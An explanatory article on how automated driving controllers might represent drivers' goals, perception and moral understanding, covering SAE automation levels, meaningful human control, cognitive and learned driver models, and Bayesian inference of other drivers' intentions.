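# Representing a driver's cognition, goals and moral understanding in automated driving control

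## What would it mean for a car to take account of a driver's mind?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform part or all of the task of driving a car. Such systems range from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front to cars that carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. They rely on measurements of physical things, such as positions, speeds, lane markings and the gap to a bicycle. How a person drives also depends on what she has noticed, where she is going and what she thinks is acceptable to do to get there, none of which a sensor can measure directly. Between 2017 and 2021, a group of engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands worked on including some of these factors in the design of automated cars. It is hard to say which parts of a driver's mind a control system could use, and in what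 form.

A driver is late for work. Her car is on a two-way city street behind a slow cyclist who weaves a little. There is room to pass, though not much, and a van is coming the other way.

Several things about this driver could matter to a system that must choose when to overtake. Her *driver state* is a measurable condition such as drowsiness, stress or distraction. Her *perception* is what she has taken in of the scene; she may have seen the cyclist and missed the van. Her *goal* is the outcome she wants, to be at her desk by nine. Her *plan* is the sequence of actions she expects to get her there: pass the cyclist now, then turn left before the lights change. A *reason* is a consideration for or against an action, such as her lateness as a reason to pass or the cyclist's safety as a reason not to pass close. *Moral understanding* is a grasp of why squeezing past would be wrong, which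 would let her judge an unfamiliar case, such as the same street with an injured child on the back seat.

Each of these can vary without the others. A calm driver and a stressed one may share a goal, and two drivers with the same goal may have different plans. Someone who has learned to leave cyclists plenty of room knows the right thing to do in most cases, but may not know what to do when the street is too narrow to follow that rule. The reason a driver acts on may also be a bad one. Philosophers call the reason a person in fact acts on a *motivating reason*, and a reason that really counts in favour of an act a *normative reason*. Being late motivates this driver, but it may not justify any extra risk to the cyclist.

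### Where a mind could enter the control loop

The controller of an automated car repeats a loop many times a second. It senses the road, predicts how the things on it will move, plans what to do, and adjusts the steering, throttle and brakes.

Stolz (2020) divides planning itself into layers. The top layer searches a street map for the best route. The next picks a manoeuvre that obeys the traffic rules, using a finite state automaton, which is a fixed set of modes (stop, yield, keep the lane) with rules for switching between them. Lower layers work out the car's trajectory, meaning its path and speed profile, keep the car to it, and drive the actuators.

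An engineer could include any aspect of the driver's mind that can be written as a number or a rule in this scheme, although the scheme has no separate component for the mind. Each aspect would take one of four forms. A *prediction* is an estimate of what someone will do next. A *target* is a value the controller tries to reach. A *constraint* is a limit that no planned trajectory may cross. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one consideration counts against another when the controller compares trajectories.

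| Part of the driver's mind | Form it could take | In the case of the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Driver state | Constraint | Do not hand the wheel back to a drowsy driver |
| Perception | Prediction | A driver who has not seen the van will not brake for it |
| Goal | Target | The office, by nine |
| Plan | Target or prediction | With a left turn just ahead, passing may gain nothing |
| Reason | Weight or constraint | Minutes saved, against the gap left to the cyclist |
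| Moral understanding | None that is obvious | An engineer can write down verdicts, but not so easily the grasp behind them |

Whoever sets up the controller takes a moral position, knowingly or not, by choosing whether to protect the cyclist with a weight or a constraint. If the cyclist's safety is a weight, the car will pass a few centimetres closer when the driver is late enough, whereas if a minimum gap is a constraint, the car will keep that gap however late the driver is.

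### Who is driving

How much of this the car has to do depends on which part of driving the system has taken over. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a standard vocabulary from the association of vehicle engineers, divides driving into three types of effort and credits the division to a 1985 chapter by the psychologist John Michon. In *Selected Writings*, an annotated list of his own papers, Michon says that one of his concerns is how to describe the various aspects of driving in a coherent model. His work on this culminated in a European project on electronic co-drivers in the early 1990s, so models of the driver have been linked to smart cars for decades.

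*Strategic* effort is trip planning, which means deciding whether to go, when, and by which route. Our driver made a strategic decision when she left the house late and took the street with the cyclists. *Tactical* effort is manoeuvring in traffic, such as deciding whether to overtake the cyclist. *Operational* effort covers the split-second corrections to steering and speed that keep the car in its lane as it passes. SAE International describes these as "pre-cognitive or innate", which suggests that a model of goals and reasons would have little to capture at this level. A driver who nudges the wheel by a degree is hardly acting on a reason she could state.

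Engineers call the tactical and operational parts together the *dynamic driving task*. SAE International excludes the strategic part because it counts such decisions as the user's, though it allows that some advanced systems may also choose the route, the timing or even the destination for purposes that the user or a dispatcher has set. So the driver keeps her goal, but a system that takes over the whole dynamic driving task also decides whether to overtake, and in that decision her goal conflicts with the cyclist's safety.

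The 2021 revision of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions* defines six levels of automation, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation), according to who performs the dynamic driving task. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both, but the human still counts as driving because she must watch the road and step in. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole task while it is engaged. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system can bring the car to a safe state by itself, within the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a typically skilled human could. One of the people behind the definitions told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the aim was "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2 and Levels 3 to 5.

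The line is clear because it separates roles. A driver who stops watching the road while using Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and someone who falls asleep behind the wheel of a Level 3 car is, in the 2018 edition, still the person who must take over. The level defines what the human should be doing, regardless of whether she is doing it or can. It also applies to a feature rather than the whole car, so our driver may change roles during a single commute. She may drive the first streets herself, supervise a Level 2 system on the ring road, and sit back while a Level 3 system drives in a traffic jam.

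That is one reason driver state got attention early. ISO's *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) sets out common concepts for the performance and state of drivers who must stay engaged or ready to take over (Levels 1 to 3). But a controller can't work out where a driver wants to go, or what she would think fair to a cyclist, from knowing that she is awake.

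### Goals and reasons on a parts list

In *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) include the driver's thinking among the components that a control description should cover. They describe city traffic in which automated cars mix with human-driven cars and cyclists, and begin by listing these components. The infrastructure components include road geometry, sensors and traffic signals. The vehicle components include radar, cameras, pedals and the automated driving system, a term they extend to aids such as adaptive cruise control, although SAE International reserves it for Levels 3 to 5. They list three components for the driver: attributes and state ("stressed, inattentive, distracted"), perception, and "Cognition and decision processing (incl., e.g., goals, plans, reasons, moral understanding, etc.)".

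The 2020 list includes a driver's cognition, goals and moral understanding alongside loop detectors, but it doesn't define them or assign any of them a sensor, and most of them drop out later in the paper. Calvert and Mecacci work through one case, a Level 4 car behind a weaving cyclist, with equations that contain two human reasons: to avoid an accident or a feeling of danger, and to keep the trip short. They assume that the driver or the designers are aware of their role, and they leave out social norms and law as too complex. The list is therefore better read as a statement of what the description should include than as a claim that anyone knew how to include it.

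The vocabulary is also unsettled. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022), a later synthesis of the Delft project, counts intentions, goals and plans all as "reasons". This category is too coarse for a controller, though it may be adequate for a theory of responsibility, because a controller can steer towards a destination but has to weigh lateness against other considerations.

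In the classical view of control, a controller's inputs cause the machine to move. The driver who is running late doesn't steer or brake in a Level 4 car, so on that view she controls nothing. But she chose to get in and set the destination, and people may well hold her responsible if the car knocks the cyclist down. Traffic engineers therefore have a reason to consider her goals, her reasons for them and her understanding of the car, because these are what still connect her to its behaviour when she isn't operating it.

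Engineers hoped to avoid a *responsibility gap*, the term Santoni de Sio and colleagues use for cases where something bad happens and it is unclear who should have prevented it and who is morally and legally responsible. They also worry about the opposite failure, in which a driver may take the blame for something she had no ability to control. The researcher Madeleine Elish has called this position a "moral crumple zone". Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion among 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that no one is or feels responsible for making sure that buyers understand the assistance systems in their cars. This is the opinion of a small group, not a measurement, but the examiners' job is to judge whether drivers are competent.

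### Meaningful human control

The Delft group proposed *meaningful human control* as the standard against both failures. The phrase comes from a debate about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many of the campaigners and governments involved converged on the principle that humans, "not computers and their algorithms", should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so remain responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) pointed out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and designers lacked a detailed theory of what this required. They offered one, and used automated cars as their first example outside the military.

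Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person present is not enough for control. Someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on is "in the loop" but controls very little. They base their idea of control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it was her own and would have responded to strong reasons for doing otherwise. A victim of brainwashing fails the first requirement, and an agoraphobic who cannot leave the house to help someone he sees in need outside fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they derive one condition for control from each requirement.

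The *tracking condition* says that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that it must be possible to demonstrate and verify the response to reasons. Getting the right result once is not enough. They borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks whether the behaviour would have changed to match if the facts or the reasons had been different. They give the example of an image classifier that sorted wolves from huskies very successfully by looking for snow in the background, and so fails when shown a husky in the snow.

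A car can fail in the same way. Suppose that it stays behind the cyclist only because a solid line forbids crossing into the other lane. The cyclist gets his space, but by luck; repaint the line and the car pulls out. (Engineers already use "tracking" for holding a car to its planned trajectory, which is a different thing altogether, and a car could do that perfectly while ignoring everybody's reasons.)

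The condition does not specify whose reasons count, and different societies could decide this differently. Calvert and Mecacci suggest that a legal system might allow more freedom to a driver rushing to the emergency room than to one rushing to work. A city can also help satisfy the condition without more capable cars by giving automated cars their own lane, away from cyclists, so that they never encounter a situation they would handle badly.

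The *tracing condition* requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of the system and of their own role. The idea is familiar from drunk driving. A man too drunk to control his car when it crashes is still responsible for the crash, because his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. With an automated car, responsibility may trace back to someone else, such as a designer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for it.

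The condition requires one person to have both kinds of understanding. Suppose engineers know that their software misjudges weaving cyclists but consider the use of the car the customer's responsibility. The customer accepts that responsibility but believes that the car copes well with cyclists. Both kinds of understanding are present, but no one person has both, so nobody is in a position to prevent the accident. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make the same argument about programmers and military commanders, and they insist that tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to find someone to blame afterwards.

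The two conditions concern different entries on the 2020 list. Tracking requires that goals, plans and reasons somehow affect what the car does. Tracing requires a person to have moral understanding, and the 2018 account explicitly does not require the system itself to have a general capacity for it. A control system might therefore have to represent a driver's reasons but not her moral understanding, as long as she or someone else in the chain actually has it.

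Meeting both conditions does not make a car good. A system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack. Calvert and Mecacci treat this control as a matter of degree, which led them to put numbers on it.

### The car's own driver and everybody else's

The 2020 list has a single heading for "Driver", but the street has at least two drivers on it, and a controller needs different things from them. The woman who is late for work is the automated car's *own driver*, the person who uses or supervises it. The person in the oncoming van is one of the *other drivers*.

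The car needs to predict whether the other driver's van will hold its line, slow down, or drift towards the middle of the road. The van driver's goals matter only so far as they help with that prediction. A model that is wrong about why she slows down but right about when will serve the controller well enough, at least until conditions change and the wrong explanation leads to wrong predictions. The car cannot ask her, and it has only a few seconds of her behaviour to go on. She has no say over where the car goes, though her safety, like the cyclist's, limits what the car may do.

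For the car's own driver, the order is nearly reversed. Predicting her movements matters while she shares the controls or may have to take them back, and her state and perception are then urgent. Otherwise the controller needs her goal, which sets its target, and perhaps her preferred trade-off between time and comfort, which could set a weight. A merely convenient assumption about her goal isn't enough, because a car that satisfies a goal she doesn't have has failed her, however smoothly it drove. She can at least be asked what she wants, and she can correct the answer. She may also be held responsible for the trip, so the car has to inform her of what it can and cannot do.

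A person's category depends on which vehicle is being considered. For an automated van coming the other way, the driver who is running late is an "other driver", and her hurry matters only because it suggests she may pull out.

A car has to predict cyclists and pedestrians as well as other drivers, and it can do so without modelling their minds. Calvert and Mecacci simulated a cyclist who has no goals and sees nothing, and whose sideways movement is a sine curve with some random noise. The simulated car chose when to pull out based on the gap it could measure at that moment, and it sometimes pulled out as the cyclist swung into its path.

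## How well can a driver's perception and decisions be modelled?

Unlike the cyclist in that simulation, the driver of the oncoming van can notice the automated car and make room for it. If the car pulls out to pass the cyclist, the room it has depends on whether she sees it in time and what she then does. A *driver model* is a computable description that predicts what a driver will perceive, decide or do. Some models derive behaviour from psychological theories of attention, evidence and expectation. Others use machine learning to reproduce recorded driving without representing the driver's mental processes.

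### A driver made of rules

In *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (2006), Salvucci built a simulated driver in ACT-R, a *cognitive architecture*, which is a computer program that is also a theory of the human mind. ACT-R sets the general limits of memory, attention and movement, and a researcher adds the knowledge for a particular task. It stores facts and current goals in memory as small units, such as "there is a car to my left", and represents skills as *production rules*, each of which triggers an action when its conditions hold. A rule takes 50 milliseconds to fire, and only one can fire at a time. The eyes and hands can move while a rule is firing, but every movement has to wait for a rule to start it, so a second task can make the driving worse.

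The simulated driver repeats a short loop of control, monitoring and decision. Control is the operational task of steering and keeping speed, while monitoring and decision are tactical.

To steer, the driver uses two points. The near point lies 10 metres ahead in the middle of the lane. The far point is the vanishing point of a straight road, the inside edge of a coming bend, or the car in front. On each pass through the loop, the steering angle φ changes by

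Δφ = k_far Δθ_far + k_near Δθ_near + k_I θ_near Δt

Here θ_near and θ_far are the visual angles to the two points, Δ is the change since the last pass, and Δt is the time since then. Salvucci sets the constants k_far, k_near and k_I to 16, 4 and 3. The terms with Δθ resist any movement of the points across the driver's view. With those terms alone, she could keep driving in a steady line half a metre off centre. The last term depends on the near angle itself and steers her back towards the centre.

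Suppose the near point is 0.02 radians to one side, which at 10 metres means the car is 20 centimetres off centre. If neither point has moved and the pass took 0.15 seconds, the correction is 3 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.009. If the far point then shifts by 0.01 radians because a bend is coming, that shift adds 16 × 0.01 = 0.16, nearly eighteen times as much. Most of the steering therefore comes from looking ahead. The driver changes lanes by switching to the near and far points of the other lane.

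On each pass, there is a 20% probability that the modelled driver monitors traffic by checking one of four areas (the left or right lane, either ahead or in the mirror) and storing what she finds. She decides whether to overtake when the car in front is less than two seconds ahead. She tries to recall a car within 40 metres in the other lane, then looks, and overtakes only if she neither remembers nor sees one. Because memories in ACT-R fade, a driver who relied on memory instead of looking could forget a car in her blind spot. Salvucci offers this as a prediction that nobody had yet tested.

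He compared the model with 11 people in a motorway simulator, using 311 minutes of their driving and 50 minutes of the model's. On bends, the average steering matched almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 is full agreement), but lane position matched much less well (0.55). In lane changes, the figures were 0.79 for steering and 0.98 for position. The model matched where people looked better during ordinary lane keeping (0.93) than during lane changes (0.65), when its gaze switched to the new lane more abruptly than theirs.

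These figures overstate how much the model predicts. They compare averages over all the drivers, and Salvucci set the most important constants by trying values and checking the fit. Two behaviours that nobody programmed are better evidence. Like the human drivers, the simulated driver drifted towards the inside of bends and hardly ever looked straight at the near point.

The model's most practical use is testing distraction. The designer of a dashboard screen can write the steps of using it as production rules, run them alongside the driving rules, and see how far the car wanders. Salvucci reports that an earlier version, used in this way, predicted the effects of dialling a mobile phone. Such tests suit a Level 2 car, whose driver must keep watching the road, but the 2006 model covers only motorway driving by an experienced driver in moderate traffic and includes no cyclists. *CogDriver*,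 a later ACT-R model, can drive for long periods in a virtual environment, making errors and learning as it goes.

Writing the rules by hand takes a lot of expert time. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NL2CA*, used language models to translate interviews with people into a formal logic of time, and then into rules for a version of ACT-R. Only statements of the form "whenever A, then B" can be converted into rules. If a driver says that she waits until the pedestrian reaches the kerb, the system marks the statement as an error, because a production rule cannot express "until". The translation into logic was right 80.6% of the time on the harder of two benchmarks. A later training stage strengthens the rules that lead to the decisions people actually made. Deng and colleagues report that the resulting agents learned the decision patterns in about 70 simulated driving trials, which is a small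 test.

### From evidence to action

The driver in Salvucci's model wants to overtake as soon as the gap falls below two seconds, but other decisions have no such clear trigger. When the automated car edges out from behind the cyclist, the van driver can't tell at once whether it is overtaking or only weaving a little. In models of *evidence accumulation*, noisy evidence in favour of an action, such as braking, builds up until it reaches a threshold, and the driver then acts. With a low threshold she reacts quickly but sometimes brakes unnecessarily, and with a high one she may brake too late.

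Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, use this equation for each possible action:

V(k) = (1 − Δt/T) V(k−1) + (Δt/T) v(k) + ε(k) σ √Δt

V(k) is the accumulated value of the action at time step k, and v(k) is the driver's estimate at that step of how good the action would be. Δt is the length of a step, and T sets how fast old evidence fades. The last term adds random noise, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. The driver acts when V exceeds the accumulated value of changing nothing by more than the threshold.

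In this invented example, Δt is 0.1 seconds, T is 0.5 seconds, the threshold is 0.4, and the value of changing nothing stays at zero. Each step therefore keeps 80% of the old total and adds 20% of the new evidence. The noisy column also adds random amounts of +0.03, +0.04, −0.01 and +0.05.

| Seconds since first sign | Weak sign (v = 0.3) | Clear sign (v = 0.6) | Clear sign with noise | Emergency (v = 1) |
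|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.216 | 0.280 | 0.360 |
| 0.3 | 0.146 | 0.293 | 0.334 | 0.488: brakes |
| 0.4 | 0.177 | 0.354 | 0.437: brakes | |
| 0.5 | 0.202 | 0.403: brakes | | |

The driver is the same in every column, yet she decides to brake after 0.3 seconds in the emergency and after 0.5 seconds when the sign is merely clear. The weak sign levels off at 0.3, so only noise could make her brake for it. (Moving the foot comes on top. Salvucci allows 0.2 seconds to prepare the movement from accelerator to brake and 0.5 to make it.)

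### How much psychology does a road crossing need?

Drivers and other road users influence each other's decisions. Markkula and colleagues studied this in drivers and pedestrians, starting with five behaviours that earlier observers had recorded. Drivers brake harder than they need to when they let a pedestrian cross, and speed up when they don't intend to let one cross. Pedestrians hesitate before a car that is yielding, and also before one that isn't yielding but has left them enough time to cross. They also often set off before a yielding car has stopped. The researchers asked which psychological theories a model needs to reproduce all five behaviours.

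In the simplest version, each person picks the action with the best value half a second ahead. The model rewards speed but applies penalties that grow with the squares of speed and acceleration. It also penalises being on a collision course and breaking priority rules. Markkula and colleagues then added theories to this base and ran each version without noise across a grid of up to 100,000 parameter settings to find out what behaviour it could produce at all.

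| Version of the model | What it reproduced | What it failed to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Value half a second ahead | Hesitation before a yielding car; setting off early | Both driver habits; hesitation before a car that isn't yielding |
| The same, plus estimates of the other's intentions | In some variants, also hesitation before a car that isn't yielding | Both driver habits |
| Long-term value, plus estimates of how the other will respond | Both driver habits; hesitation before a yielding car; setting off early | Hesitation before a car that isn't yielding |
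| The same, plus noisy perception and evidence accumulation | All five | |

The failures show what each part does. A simulated driver who looks only half a second ahead gains nothing by braking harder than necessary, because the pedestrian responds later than that. If she values the whole future, with later rewards counting for less, she can work out that extra braking now will get the pedestrian across sooner, but only if she also expects the pedestrian to respond to what she does.

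To make the simulated pedestrian hesitate, Markkula and colleagues had to add noise to what she sees. Adding it to her valuation of her options made her speed vary at random in both directions. With noisy perception, she is equally likely to estimate the car's arrival as too early or too late, but overestimating how much time she has is far more dangerous than underestimating it. The possible errors therefore make stepping out look worse overall, and she slows down.

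Two experiments then tested the model against people. In the first, 60 participants in a virtual-reality room chose when to cross between two approaching cars, over 7,200 trials. When the second car yielded, some crossed early and others waited until it had almost stopped. Only versions of the model with both evidence accumulation and *Bayesian perception*, which combines each noisy observation with what the person already expected, reproduced this split. In the second, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met in pairs on a shared virtual street 1,280 times. Who went first depended on how far away the car was and whether there was a zebra crossing, and two simulated road users produced much the same pattern.

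Markkula and colleagues did not fit the model to either experiment, so its match with the results is stronger evidence than Salvucci's curves. However, they did discard parameter settings in which the simulated people tended to freeze. The simulated drivers also speed up less than real drivers do to claim priority. Even a good match does not prove that people reason this way, and Markkula and colleagues accept that the brain may use rules of thumb that involve no prediction.

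This modelling covers only one car meeting one pedestrian, but it suggests a more general lesson for a controller, which is that other road users react to what the automated car does. Prediction software usually estimates their movements as if the car had no effect on them. The van driver, for example, may slow down because the car edges out. A controller that doesn't account for this could wait behind the cyclist for a gap it might have helped to create, or brake so timidly for a pedestrian that she never trusts it enough to cross.

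### When does the clock start?

An accumulation model requires a time at which evidence starts to accumulate. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets that time by switching on a brake light. On the street, there is no equally clear starting point, because the van driver has seen the automated car for several seconds before it does anything that affects her.

Waymo (2022), the driverless-car company, proposed measuring a driver's response time from the moment her expectation fails, because until then she has nothing to react to. One standard measure of this failure, or surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she thought it 90% likely that a car would stay behind a cyclist, seeing it stay there carries 0.15 bits of surprise, while seeing it pull out, if she thought that only 2% likely, carries 5.6 bits. When a manoeuvre is gradual, surprise builds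 gradually and the driver responds later.

How reaction times are modelled matters for safety tests that ask whether an attentive human would have avoided a crash. According to Waymo, traditional methods that ignore urgency model human drivers as reacting too slowly in fast-developing conflicts and too quickly in slow ones. A test built on these methods would be too easy for an automated car in a sudden emergency and too hard in a gradual one. Waymo has an interest in how this benchmark is set, but its correction would not always make the test easier.

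*Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) computes the expectations with machine-learned models of traffic. It proposes using the resulting measures both during development and on board the automated car, which could then check how predictable its driving is to others.

*Active inference* extends the idea from reacting to planning. In this theory, which comes from neuroscience, an agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

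expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the plan's expected outcomes fit what the driver prefers, such as making progress and not crashing. Epistemic value measures how much the plan will reduce her uncertainty. Engström and Wei (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, applied the theory to driving past an object that blocks the view, and to dividing glances between the road and a second task. In both cases, human-like caution emerged without a separate rule for it. A driver who can't see round a parked lorry has a reason to position her car for a better view, because knowing what is there helps her get past.

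The word "surprise" can mislead here because active inference treats preferred outcomes as expected ones. A crash therefore counts as surprising partly because the driver doesn't want it. This is mathematically convenient, but it makes it easy to forget that someone had to specify the driver's preferences.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built the most detailed version for emergencies. Their simulated driver perceives the angle that another vehicle takes up in the field of view and how fast that angle grows, rather than the vehicle's distance, and does not notice growth that is too slow. The model then generates many possible paths for the other vehicle, giving more weight to those that follow the rules of the road. Without this weighting, the simulated driver would swerve away from every car in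 the next lane. The weighting weakens once the other vehicle breaks a rule.

Surprise builds up as the driver's current plan becomes less suitable. If surprise is below a threshold, she extends the plan by one step. Once it reaches the threshold, she drops the plan and picks a new one from a limited set of candidates. Moving her foot between pedals adds 0.2 seconds.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model's parameters by hand on two scenarios, one in which a car ahead brakes hard and one in which an oncoming vehicle cuts across the lane. The human data came from a meta-analysis of braking experiments, real-world recordings from the United States and Africa, and a British simulator study. They then used the same settings for a third scenario, from a Canadian study, in which a car from the right fails to give way. They report that the model closely reproduced when people responded, which manoeuvre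 they chose and how they carried it out. When following a car at 15 metres per second with a gap of 1.5 seconds, the model typically only braked. In a run at 25 metres per second with a one-second gap, it braked and steered.

The unseen scenario is the most impressive part, though the modellers gave the simulated driver the applicable traffic rule in each case, and the other vehicle never reacted to the driver. Four of the seven authors work for Waymo.

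### Copying drivers instead of explaining them

Someone who wants to fill a simulated city with traffic may not care about looming or thresholds. In their 2026 survey, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, note that popular traffic simulators still move cars by simple rules or replay recorded trajectories, and miss much of the variety of real driving. Machine learning offers an alternative, and its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*. A neural network learns to copy recorded drivers by making this average as small as possible:

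L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(π_θ(s_i), a_i)

For each of N recorded moments, s_i is the situation, a_i is what the human driver did, and π_θ(s_i) is what the network would do with its current settings θ. The penalty ℓ grows with the difference between the two actions. No term in the formula represents attention, expectation or hesitation, so any effect they have on the output is not separately identified.

Schumann and colleagues grant that learned models cover a far wider range of traffic than any hand-built model, and that they produce whole trajectories rather than a single reaction time. But averaging over recordings can hide failures in rare emergencies. If one recording in 10,000 contains an emergency, a network can get every emergency wrong and still match the human driver in 99.99% of recordings. Schumann and colleagues say this shortage of dangerous moments is the main reason it is hard to reproduce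 how people avoid collisions by learning from data alone.

Another problem appears only when the trained network starts to drive. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish *open-loop* use, in which the network produces one fixed trajectory from a starting situation, from *closed-loop* use, in which it responds at every step to what has happened since. In a closed loop, a small error can lead the car into a position that no recorded driver was ever in, so the network has no example to copy. Markkula and colleagues cite analyses showing that a model trained to stay close to human trajectories does not necessarily interact as humans do. A simulated driver could stay within centimetres of the recorded path and still leave out the slight extra braking that a pedestrian would take as a signal to cross.

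Models that explain drivers' decisions can sometimes predict them as accurately as data-driven models do. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) compared a cognitive model with established data-driven models at predicting whether drivers would take a gap in traffic. The cognitive model performed as well or better on several real-world datasets. However, taking a gap is exactly the kind of decision that such cognitive theories describe, so the result doesn't show that they could model a driver's behaviour throughout a roundabout.

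When a mechanistic model makes a wrong prediction, an engineer can check whether the simulated driver missed a van, for example, or saw it and misjudged its speed. A behaviour-cloning network doesn't separate these two errors, and naming part of a network doesn't separate them either. For example, the driver-monitoring system in *Cognitive-Causal Multi-Task Learning with Psychological State Conditioning for Assistive Driving Perception* (Inoshita, Hayashida and Imanishi, 2026) contains a "psychological state" signal that it learned without any psychological labels.

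For now, the sensible choice of model depends on the task. A controller that has to predict the behaviour of many road users several times a second needs the breadth of a learned model, and can use a measure of surprise to detect when its predictions no longer match what road users do. A safety test needs learned driver models for ordinary traffic, but for rare emergencies, a model that derives its responses from known limits of sight and movement is more trustworthy. The approaches can also be combined. For example, a learned model can supply the expectations and an accumulation model the timing of the response.

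### Where the driver's goal comes from

Salvucci's driver model decides to overtake when the car in front is less than two seconds ahead. This rule ignores the driver's reasons for hurrying, such as being late for work. Salvucci separates differences in drivers' mental "hardware", such as slower thinking with age, from differences in "software", such as knowledge and strategy, and his group had modelled only the hardware differences. A later paper, *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026), describes earlier active-inference models as leaving out feelings, and adds signals for how pleasant and how arousing a situation is.

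These models explain how and when a driver acts, but mostly take her goals as given. In the active-inference model, the modellers set the driver's desired speed. In the experiment with pairs, Markkula and colleagues asked both participants to imagine that they were late for a meeting, so that neither would be too passive. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a car on the street isn't told the van driver's goals and would have to infer them from behaviour, which is a separate problem.

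A model can also get drivers' behaviour nearly right without showing their motive. Markkula and colleagues wonder whether real drivers speed up past a waiting pedestrian partly to shorten the pedestrian's wait, which might explain why their simulated drivers do this too little. The reward in their equations includes only the driver's own progress, effort and risk, along with the priority rules, and has no term for other people's time.

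## How can a car infer what other drivers are trying to do?

An automated car has to infer the van driver's goal from her movements, the context and the traffic rules, as Rahmani and colleagues note. One way to do this is *inverse planning*, which starts with the driver's actions and works out which goal would explain them, whereas ordinary planning works out which actions would reach a given goal.

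The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the car sees the action. P(action | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that a driver with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the last step is to scale the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the van is approaching a junction where 30% of vehicles turn and 70% go straight on. Drivers brake here with probability 0.8 if they are about to turn and 0.2 if they are not. The probability that a vehicle brakes and turns is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the probability that it brakes and goes straight on is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the van brakes, the probability that it will turn therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63.

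Drivers also brake for people. Suppose a parked lorry blocks the automated car's view of the pavement, and there is a 10% chance that a pedestrian is stepping out from behind it. If he is, the van driver can see him and will certainly brake, wherever she is going. The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 therefore apply only if nobody is there.

| What might be true | Prior | Probability of braking | Product | Probability after braking |
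|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning, no pedestrian | 0.27 | 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.489 |
| Turning, pedestrian | 0.03 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.068 |
| Straight on, no pedestrian | 0.63 | 0.2 | 0.126 | 0.285 |
| Straight on, pedestrian | 0.07 | 1 | 0.070 | 0.158 |

The probability of turning is now only 0.56, while the probability of a pedestrian has risen from 0.10 to 0.23. Near a school, where the prior probability of a pedestrian might be 0.3, the same braking would raise it to 0.53.

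The car has to infer whether the van is turning and whether there is a pedestrian together, because either could explain the braking. If the van were clearly turning, the probability of a pedestrian would fall to 0.12, since the turn would largely explain the braking. If the van were clearly going straight on, that probability would rise to 0.36.

### Where the likelihoods come from

The 0.8 and 0.2 in this example are invented. A working system needs such numbers for junctions where nobody has counted braking vans. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, derive them from the assumption that drivers are roughly rational. Their system, IGP2, lists possible goals for each nearby vehicle, such as the visible end of each road it could take. It then compares two plans for each goal:

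likelihood = exp(β(r̄ − r̂))

Here r̂ is the reward of the best plan to the goal from the place where the car first saw the vehicle, and r̄ is the reward of a plan that includes everything the vehicle has done since and then continues to the goal as well as possible. A *reward function* scores each outcome by how much an agent wants it. IGP2's is a weighted sum of driving time, jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), path curvature and distance to the vehicle in front.

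If the vehicle has driven exactly as it should for a given goal, the two rewards are equal and the likelihood is 1. The worse its driving has been for that goal, the larger the gap between the rewards and the lower the likelihood. β sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the gap grows, and so how rational drivers are assumed to be. Albrecht and colleagues set β to 1. A gap of 0.22 then gives a likelihood of 0.80 and a gap of 1.61 gives 0.20, which would reproduce the junction example.

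IGP2 builds the plans from a small library of manoeuvres, such as following a lane, changing lanes, turning, giving way and stopping, and uses the same library to choose what the automated car should do. Once a second it runs 30 short simulations. In each one it draws a goal and a trajectory for every other vehicle according to their probabilities, and tries a sequence of manoeuvres for the car. The car then performs the first manoeuvre of the sequence that did best. This technique, *Monte Carlo tree search*, is common in programs that play board games.

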